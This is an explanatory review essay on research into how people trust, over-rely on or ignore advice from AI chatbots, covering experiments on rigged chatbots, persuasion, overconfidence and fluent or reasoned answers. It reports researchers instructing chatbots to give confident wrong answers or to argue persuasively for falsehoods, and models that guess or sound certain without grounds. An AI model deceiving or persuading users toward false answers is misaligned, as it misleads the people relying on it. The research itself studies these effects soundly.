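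Their experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10 cents. If it did, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Participants answered seven problems of this type. Those with access to AI had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, built into each page of the test. They could ask it about the problem, chat to it about something else or ignore it. They didn't know that hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

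In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a laboratory. The 121 people without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. The 238 people with AI solved 71.0% of the problems when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. They reported an average confidence of 77.0% in their answers, compared with 65.3% for people without AI.

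Study 2 added time pressure by giving about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. All participants had the chatbot except on one randomly placed problem. On that problem, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with a time limit solved 12.1% of problems when it was wrong and 71.3% when it was right, far above the 46.9% for people working alone without a limit.

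In Study 3 (450 participants), one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the chatbot's advice in general. The table below gives the rates for problems on which people opened the chat.

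| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The drop between the two Study 2 conditions could be due to chance, but the improvement in Study 3 is large and clear. Even with payment and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no AI.

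Across the three studies, people who said they trusted AI were misled more by its mistakes, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or did well on a short reasoning test were misled less.

### How many errors the advice caused

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, summed up the result for readers of The Next Web as people accepting wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That figure covers only the problems on which people opened the chat. In Study 1, they opened it on 52.8% of the problems for which it was set to give a wrong answer, and followed the answer on 79.8% of those. They therefore followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the problems where one was available.

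People also chose when to ask the chatbot, and they probably asked more often when they were stuck. If they had no answer of their own, they gave up very little by accepting the chatbot's.

A more serious problem with the 80% is that the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people come up with by themselves. Shaw and Nave didn't record what participants thought before they opened the chat, so some of those who "followed" the wrong advice may have already believed it. The comparison with people who had no AI is more informative. They got 54.2% of the problems wrong, while people whose chatbot was wrong got 68.5% wrong, so the wrong advice caused about 14 extra errors for every 100 problems.

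But this figure understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot, because it includes problems on which they never opened the chat. If an unopened chat window has no effect, the whole loss comes from the 52.8% of problems on which people opened it, and the loss on those problems is about 27 points. That assumption is reasonable, because people in Study 2 who used the chatbot once or never did about as well as people without it. On this estimate, consulting the chatbot when it was wrong turned roughly one answer in four from right to wrong, which is a big effect but far below four in five.

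Although the instructions made the chatbot wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the problems overall, compared with 45.8% for people without it. If people kept behaving as they did in Study 1, they would solve more problems with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right on more than about 36% of them.

### Whether "surrender" is the right word

To measure surrender, Shaw and Nave looked at the problems where someone had opened the chat and received a wrong answer. They classed 73.2% of these as surrender, meaning the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7% as offloading, meaning the person rejected it and solved the problem. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected it and still got the problem wrong.

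This method counts answers, but surrender by definition involves minimal scrutiny, which is harder to observe. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully, tried the sum, made a mistake and agreed with the wrong answer would count as having surrendered. The method would miss a person who copied a right answer without reading the question, though she seems to fit the definition better.

Participants also had a decent reason to believe the chatbot. Nobody had told them it was rigged, and people who use ChatGPT for simple sums are used to it being right far more than half the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments on a different effect of AI advice, but they have the same limitation because they used questions that the AI almost always got wrong. Neither set of experiments can measure how carefully people treat a chatbot they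 know to be usually right.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is statistically superior. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". He named two findings as the signs of surrender: people with a wrong AI do worse than they would have without it, and they are more confident.

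The drop in accuracy is weak evidence of carelessness, because anyone who relies on a source at all will do worse when it is wrong. The rise in confidence is more worrying, but part of it was justified. People with AI were about 12 points more confident than people without it and about 5 points more accurate. Confidence exceeded accuracy in both groups, by about 20 points without AI and about 26 with it. In Study 3, where participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

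The best argument for calling this surrender is that the problems were easy to check. Most adults can add 10 cents to $1.10, whereas the tenant can't test a claim about rent law without finding the law. In Study 3, payment and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, and each person had the chatbot for only six problems, so many participants could evidently have caught the mistakes all along and hadn't tried. That is hard to describe as sensible reliance on an expert, although not trying may be sensible enough if nothing depends on the answer.

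Some participants may have been unable to check, however. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026), which uses a version of the same test, notes that scores may measure skill with numbers as well as willingness to reflect. Someone who is bad at arithmetic can reasonably ask a chatbot.

*What does the CRT measure?* (2023) argues that the problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test offer a kind of misleading testimony, and that some people do badly because they are more inclined to trust what they are told. Deference is not irrational, so a low score need not be a sign of irrationality. If this is right, participants whose chatbot was wrong got the same bad hint twice, first from the problem and then from the chatbot.

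The experiments also don't show that a third system is needed to explain people's behaviour. Earlier research had found that people follow both good and bad advice. To show that AI affects people differently, Shaw and Nave would have needed a group that got the same answers from a person or a printed sheet.

Still, other researchers have quickly adopted the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies it to students who spent less time on mathematics problems and retained less knowledge when generative AI was available. That loss of learning may matter more than a few wrong answers on a test. But a student who copies a correct solution and learns nothing has a different problem from one who believes a false answer, and using one word for both makes it easy to cite evidence of the first as evidence of the second.

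### Talking people out of a right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments that avoid some of these difficulties by recording everyone's answers before the advice and giving everyone advice, whether or not they would have asked for it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The adviser built up a record of being right or wrong over the first four discussions, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much that record mattered.

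Their third experiment, with 420 students, is the cleanest test of deference. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who finished with the wrong answer had changed their mind. Only about 3% would have done so by chance.

Among students who talked to a chatbot and never learned which answers were correct, 38% gave up their correct answer if the chatbot had been right in all four earlier discussions, and 48% did if it had been wrong in all four. The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the chatbot's bad record made students less likely to follow it. Among students who learned the correct answer after each discussion, 67% gave up their correct answer if the chatbot had been right every time, but only 21% did if it had been wrong every time.

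The 67% probably reflects the most reasonable behaviour in the experiment, though it may look like the most alarming number. Each student had got two of the four earlier questions wrong with great confidence, and had just seen the chatbot correct them on both. They therefore had good evidence that its answers were more reliable than their own and that their certainty was a poor guide. The feedback taught them to trust the chatbot, which then gave them a wrong answer.

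These results also help interpret the third Wharton study, which introduced payment and feedback together. Jones and colleagues varied feedback by itself, and it was enough for people to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

Conversation made the chatbot more persuasive. In the same experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation with it switched to the wrong answer on the last question, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message claiming that answer was correct. But the chatbot's arguments also helped students tell when it was right. In the earlier discussions, when it disagreed with students who were getting no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. With the one-line message, the figures were 25% and 32%, so students could not tell which messages to believe.

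Participants could tell good arguments from bad only when they already had some confidence about the question. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant was very unsure about, and on that question the chatbot was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one. The tenant is in a similar position, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know.

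The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with a human 65%. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the chatbot guessed it was an AI. The human advisers were less persuasive than a housing lawyer would have been. They were other participants, who often had to defend answers they didn't believe, and the chatbot's messages were about four times as long as theirs.

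All four experiments probably overstate how often an ordinary chatbot would talk someone out of a right answer. Jones and colleagues instructed the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. Without those instructions, a chatbot that gets rent law wrong may well change its answer when the tenant objects. On the other hand, the participants' instructions warned them that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, a stronger warning than many people get from the chatbots they use every day.

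### Ignoring advice that is right

Researchers have paid less attention to people who reject or never seek good advice. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 studies reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also criticizes this imbalance and argues that under-reliance can do just as much harm.

The Wharton results also show some under-reliance. In Study 1, people got 29% of the problems wrong even when the chatbot would have given them the right answer. They rarely rejected right advice once they had seen it, so those rejections account for at most about 4 of the 29 percentage points. The rest came from problems where they never asked the chatbot. Some of them may have wanted to work the problem out for themselves, which is a good reason not to ask.

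In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help were slightly too cautious overall. They missed 3.9% of the chances to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI happened to give the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time. Teams in that position are mostly trusting their own judgment, although they appear to be trusting AI too much.

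The two kinds of error can be hard to separate in other studies too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people help based on an AI model's top two answers. The help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and made no significant difference on those it got wrong. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of over-reliance, but we would expect the same result if the help was sometimes useful and otherwise did little damage.

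Under-reliance is easy to overlook because nobody can point to a bad answer that caused it. If a chatbot wrongly tells the tenant that an unlawful rent increase is lawful and she pays it, she can show someone the conversation. She loses the same money if the chatbot correctly tells her the increase is unlawful but she pays anyway because she doesn't trust chatbots.

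## Testing whether people still notice what they do not know

The tenant who asked a chatbot about her rent could have decided that she still didn't know whether the increase was lawful, and held off paying until she found out. That would have been suspending judgement, or declining to answer because one does not know enough. The experiments with rigged chatbots don't show how often people do this, because Shaw and Nave counted right and wrong answers, and Jones and colleagues gave participants two options.

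### When an answer is worth giving

Choosing an answer and deciding whether to give it are separate decisions. Someone may think that Canberra is more likely than Sydney to be the capital of Australia and still be too unsure to say so. The second decision depends on a confidence threshold, which should be higher when a wrong answer would do more harm. Suppose a neighbour asks the tenant whether his own rent increase is lawful. She can guess if he is just making conversation, but she should be much surer if he plans to withhold his rent on her word.

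If a right answer gains g, a wrong one costs c and declining costs nothing, then a person who is right with probability p should answer when pg is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c / (g + c)

When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. It rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses three times what a right answer gains, and to 90% if it loses nine times as much. If wrong answers lose nothing, the threshold is zero, and guessing is always at least as good as declining.

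In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this last case explains why language models so often guess. Developers compare models on standard tests, and nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model optimised for them will do better by guessing. When they asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They propose telling models how confident they must be to answer, and penalising wrong answers to match. Until developers do something like this, a user can't assume that a chatbot would have declined if it had no good answer.

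### Six questions about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer any question. Some participants also had access to Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

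In Study 1a (314 people), participants with AI could choose whether to send each question to the model. They declined to answer 6% of the questions, while participants without AI declined 36%. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b (310 people) used replies it had produced earlier. In that study, participants with AI declined 3% of the questions and those without it declined 44%.

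In the other three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 2 (812 people), participants also said how confident they were in each answer. Study 3 (843 people) dropped the confidence question, which might have encouraged guessing, and included a reminder of the payment rule every time. In Study 4 (853 people), the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

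| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The advice had this effect even when people did not seek it out, since the results of Study 4 look much like those of Study 3. Unpaid participants with AI also answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

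Unpaid participants seem to have copied most of the replies they saw. Two of the 18 stored replies contained an answer the researchers accepted (white shirts for the team in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and a green turtle in *Momo*). Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11%, and the unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

Payment helped a little. In Study 2, it reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six, and in Study 3 from 5.3 to 4.5. In Study 4, people couldn't avoid the advice, but payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Some of them must therefore have rejected advice they would otherwise have followed. They were still right only about half as often as people who had never seen the advice.

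Before collecting the data for each of these three studies, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that payment would make people decline questions more often and that AI would weaken this effect. They did not find that AI weakened it in any of the studies. In Study 3, for example, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Proportionally, payment had a larger effect with AI, where it made declining more than four times as common, than without AI, where it made declining less than a third more common. But even when paid, people with AI declined only 8% of the questions.

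### What it cost to answer

Participants won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they should have answered only when they had a better than even chance of being right. The results allow a rough estimate of how much people lost by answering too often. The percentages of correct answers are shares of all six questions, including the ones people declined, so subtracting the correct and declined shares from 100% gives the share answered wrong.

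In Study 3, paid participants with AI got 16.0% of the questions right, declined 7.8%, and got the other 76.2% wrong. On average they lost about 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over the six, whereas they would have lost nothing by declining every question. The same calculation gives losses of 38 cents in Study 2 and 39 cents in Study 4. Paid participants without AI lost between 3 and 7 cents.

People without AI were fairly good at deciding when to answer. They were right on 42% to 45% of the questions they chose to answer, just short of the 50% they needed to break even. People with AI were right on only 15% to 18%.

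### A lower threshold or misplaced confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. Their confidence data also fit a simpler explanation, that people were too confident in their answers. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, far above the 50% at which answering starts to pay. If they were really that confident, they were right to answer. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, saw less downside in committing to an answer, or mistook fluency for knowledge.

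In Study 2, unpaid participants with AI were badly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of such days. Participants without AI came close, with an average confidence of 29.6 and 28% of their answers right. Those with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 but got only 10% right. The 46-point difference in confidence is much larger than the 12-point rise Shaw and Nave found in their first study.

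The results from unpaid participants are less damning than they look, because those participants lost nothing by being wrong. Their threshold for answering under the payoff rule was zero, so it made sense to answer every question. It is more surprising that people without AI declined so many. Perhaps people dislike making up answers, but don't feel they are doing so when they pass on an AI's answer. The researchers also counted tentative answers such as "green?" as answers, so some people who gave them may have known they were unsure.

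As in the Wharton experiments, no participants used an AI that was usually right. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the models often answered correctly, although all three failed to identify the car that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People who expect AI to be that accurate have good reason to say "I don't know" less often. The experiments again had no group that got the same wrong answers from another source, so they don't show that AI suppresses doubt more than a person or a website would. Film trivia also may not be a good guide to how people handle questions about rent or medicine, where they have more reason to hesitate.

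Press reports made the effect look simpler than it was. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines two large effects that were found in different groups of people. In Study 1b, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. In Study 2, confidence rose from 30% to 76%, while the share of declined questions fell from 17% to 1%.

An older experiment found the opposite effect for the internet. The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things* reports that Evan Risko and colleagues asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is. People with internet access were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know. They had to say whether they knew the answer before looking it up, and if they said no, they had to search for it. In the film experiments, people could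 see the AI's answer before deciding whether to give one of their own. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that it matters whether people ask themselves what they know before or after they see an answer.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

The confidence question in Study 2 asked people how sure they were of their answers. Someone could be 76% sure that a uniform was blue because she trusted the AI, while knowing that she had no idea herself. Mistakenly believing that you know or understand something yourself is a different error, and psychologists had found evidence of it before chatbots became common.

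Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, reported nine experiments in which searching the internet made people more confident in their own understanding. According to the paper's summary, quoted on the blog Information Literacy (2015), the effect remained after controlling for time and content, extended to questions unrelated to the search, and was not explained by general overconfidence. The blog adds that the effect appeared even when the search turned up nothing. If so, people were not just reporting what they had learned. Fisher later wrote that a flight without Wi-Fi can be a rude reminder that the knowledge we can usually look up is not our own.

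Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. This makes it harder to predict how a chatbot will affect confidence, because the tenant typed a question, as a searcher does, but then read a finished reply. Chatbots might inflate confidence less if the effect comes from hunting through pages, but just as much if it comes from asking a question and getting a response.

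The way a chatbot presents its help can change how well people judge what they have learned. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs meant to make people think more. Users of the standard chatbot felt that they understood the material well, but they learned the least on an objective measure. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest learning gains. People's sense of their understanding was closest to their actual understanding when they worked with explanations from a "future self", though this version took more mental effort.

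*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no such problem in a larger experiment with 704 people. Participants predicted their scores on a later six-question test, and on average every group did better than it had predicted. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. If AI had given people a strong illusion of knowledge, the AI group should have overestimated its scores. Perhaps expecting a test made people more modest than they would have been if asked how well they understood the material.

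*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that relying on external systems can make people think they know more than they do and credit themselves with information they got elsewhere. But a review of negative effects will tend to leave out results like the one above, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### Judging how well one did with AI

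People can also overestimate how well they have just done with AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants scored 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 for people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they thought they had scored 16.5.

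In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, AI improved people's performance without clearly making them worse at judging it. The researchers added a group without AI and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. The AI group scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while the group without AI scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6, so both overestimated by nearly four points.

The two groups were also about equally bad at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the second study, people with AI were on average 86% confident when they were right and 83% confident when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 73% for people without AI. People whose confidence hardly differs between right and wrong answers can't use it much to decide what to check.

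Even if the errors were equally large, they may have had different causes. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in the questions and taking its answers. Someone who works this way can judge her own score only by judging ChatGPT's. Participants thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the problems by itself, but it averaged 13.7 when the researchers ran it alone. That four-point overestimate could account for most of their error about their own scores. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

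People may also underestimate how often they turn to AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants used it on simple tasks significantly more than people predicted they would. Using it did not save them a significant amount of time, and those who worked alone reported less mental effort. A person who wants to know how much she relies on a chatbot would probably learn more from her chat history than from her impression.

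### Telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones

If people's confidence in their work depends on their confidence in the AI, it matters how well they can judge its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three language models. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to their own answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

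Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal confidence matched their accuracy much better than people's estimates did, a difference they call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People used to a better record would guess too high.

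A person can also be well calibrated and still not know which answers to doubt. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time and the tenant is 60% confident in every answer. She is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use her confidence to choose which answers to check.

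Steyvers and colleagues measured sensitivity as how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Confidence unrelated to accuracy would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The models are now old, so the size of this gap may have changed. But the result shows that a model can have useful information about its own reliability that doesn't reach the user.

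The wording of the answers could convey some of this information. In a second set of experiments, explanations included the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" to describe the model's confidence, and people adjusted their own confidence accordingly. When the researchers considered only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

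This didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they rejected its answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants had to choose an answer even when they had good reason to doubt the model's, whereas a tenant who reads that a chatbot isn't sure whether a rent cap applies can leave the question open and look up the rule.

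## Finding what makes a fluent answer pass for knowledge

The tenant knew too little about rent law to judge the chatbot's reply by its content, so she had to judge it by how it was written. It read easily, sounded sure and gave reasons. People often judge one another by such cues, and researchers have now tested several of them on AI answers. Some matter less than people have warned.

### Text that is easy to read

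Fluency is the ease with which people read and understand a text. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found a similar effect when they showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the legible statements true slightly more often. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and more often true, so people treat ease as evidence of truth, even when it comes from the colour of the letters.

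AI text tends to be easier to read than human text. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI model, and found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of the pairs. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited scientific abstracts felt more confident about their edits when they had started from an AI-written draft. Most of that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how readable people found the abstracts. This is only indirect evidence about belief, because the editors were rating their own work, not whether the findings were true.

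Readability seems to matter less with news stories. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), readers gave AI-generated fake stories an average credibility rating of 3.37 and true stories 3.27, even though the fake ones were slightly harder to read by a standard formula. News readers can also consider whether the event is likely, whereas few of the people who saw the sentence about Osorno could have known where it was. Fluency probably matters most when readers, like the tenant, have little else to judge by.

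### Confidence and precise figures

People also take confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* cites a mock trial in which jurors rated the more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. In a later experiment, people believed a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one who described the same accident. They began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience.

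*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how a confident tone affects readers of AI explanations. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture and scenario, with an AI model's moral verdict and the steps that supposedly led to it. The researchers left some explanations intact and planted an error in others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied the wording, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt".

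Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their trust in the system hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 on a seven-point scale, so asking users how much they trust a chatbot would have missed the effect of tone on error reporting. However, the percentages seem to include explanations that contained no error, so part of the drop with the confident tone may be a drop in false alarms.

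Hedging is useful only if the hedged answers are the wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read records of an AI system following instructions to place puzzle pieces, and judged whether it had placed them correctly. When the researchers used their knowledge of the right placements to decide which messages to hedge, the system's apparent confidence fell from about 85 to 58 out of 100, and people got better at telling right placements from wrong ones. When they instead used the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its mistakes on this task, the system sounded just as doubtful, but people's judgement did not improve in the same way.

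In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames the confident tone on training. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to give the kind people prefer, which tends to be a complete answer rather than an admission of doubt. Suppose a model trained this way is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply begins "The answer is", a user who believes them all will be wrong 30% of the time without any warning.

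DeVilling's examples come from models from 2024. One model, which had no access to a clock, answered that it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo. A person who gives the time to the minute has nearly always looked at a clock, so their precision is evidence that they checked, but the model's precision was not.

Precise figures can mislead language models too. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much sources influenced four models. Sources with bogus numbers influenced them almost as much as sources with plausible ones, while sources with a bogus method had hardly any influence. Letting the models reason before answering did not remove the weakness. Someone who asks a second chatbot whether the first one's statistics look right may therefore learn very little.

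People sometimes resist a confident machine. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI system judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive and reported how confident it was. People wrongly rejected its confident verdicts that someone was lying. Perhaps they were reluctant to call a person a liar on a machine's word, a concern that doesn't arise with ordinary factual questions such as the time in Tokyo.

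### Conversational manner

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatty style makes false information more believable. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style, and then rated how credible the assistant was.

People who got the more conversational version found it more credible. Some of the answers were absurd. One was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

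Liao and Sundar trace the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Most people hold some version of this belief, which makes them wary when a machine advises them on their health. A conversational style keeps the belief from coming to mind and so, on this account, removes one of people's usual reasons for doubting the assistant without giving them a new reason to believe it.

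In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a conversation also changed more minds than a one-line message, but the conversation contained arguments that the message lacked. Liao and Sundar's comparison is a better test of manner, but the assistant was wrong every time. It therefore doesn't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling good answers from bad or raises their trust in both equally. The experiment also measured credibility after a single exchange, and someone could find the ginger claim fairly credible without giving up chemotherapy.

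### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots now show some of their "thinking" before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this display leads people to defer to them. It reports no experiment of its own, so its account is a hypothesis to test.

On this account, a display such as "First I identify the relevant variables, then I evaluate them" looks like a person thinking, so users come to believe the system can reason. That belief makes deference possible but doesn't explain it, since we know other people can reason and most of us still wouldn't ask a random stranger to calculate a dose of medicine. Users defer only if they also think the system reasons better than they do, and decades of publicity about machines that outperform people have prepared them to think so. In an earlier study that the paper cites, when AI explanations contradicted known medical facts,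 some clinicians concluded that the model must know something they didn't.

Some evidence supports the first step. *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that when people went to a chatbot for help, seeing its thinking changed how warm, empathetic and competent they judged it to be. They described a version that showed no thinking as less warm and felt that it made little effort.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) directly tested whether displayed reasoning also makes people accept wrong answers. They recruited 125 people who had finished secondary school and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1. Half of these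 answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. They were split into five groups, which differed in what they saw alongside the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
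| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They were therefore better at telling the two apart, and the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as in the group that saw arguments on both sides. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. These results are more favorable to displayed reasoning than the paper's conclusion, which is that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really help.

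None of these differences is reliable. Each group had 25 people, so each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, and a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. The summary row is the most relevant to everyday users, because the big American developers show summaries instead of the full reasoning. The summary did no visible harm here.

People judged answers less accurately when they felt the reasoning had helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their verdicts were correct. Reasoning that looks muddled may be a useful warning, but people gave too much credit to reasoning that looks clear, especially as the displayed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

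### Human likeness and agreement

People attributed minds to machines long before chatbots could write well. In the 1960s, users credited ELIZA with understanding and empathy, though it was a simple program that mostly turned their own sentences back into questions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the name "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind language that resembles human communication. Pareidolia is the experience of seeing a face in a cloud, which persists even when people know they are looking at a cloud.

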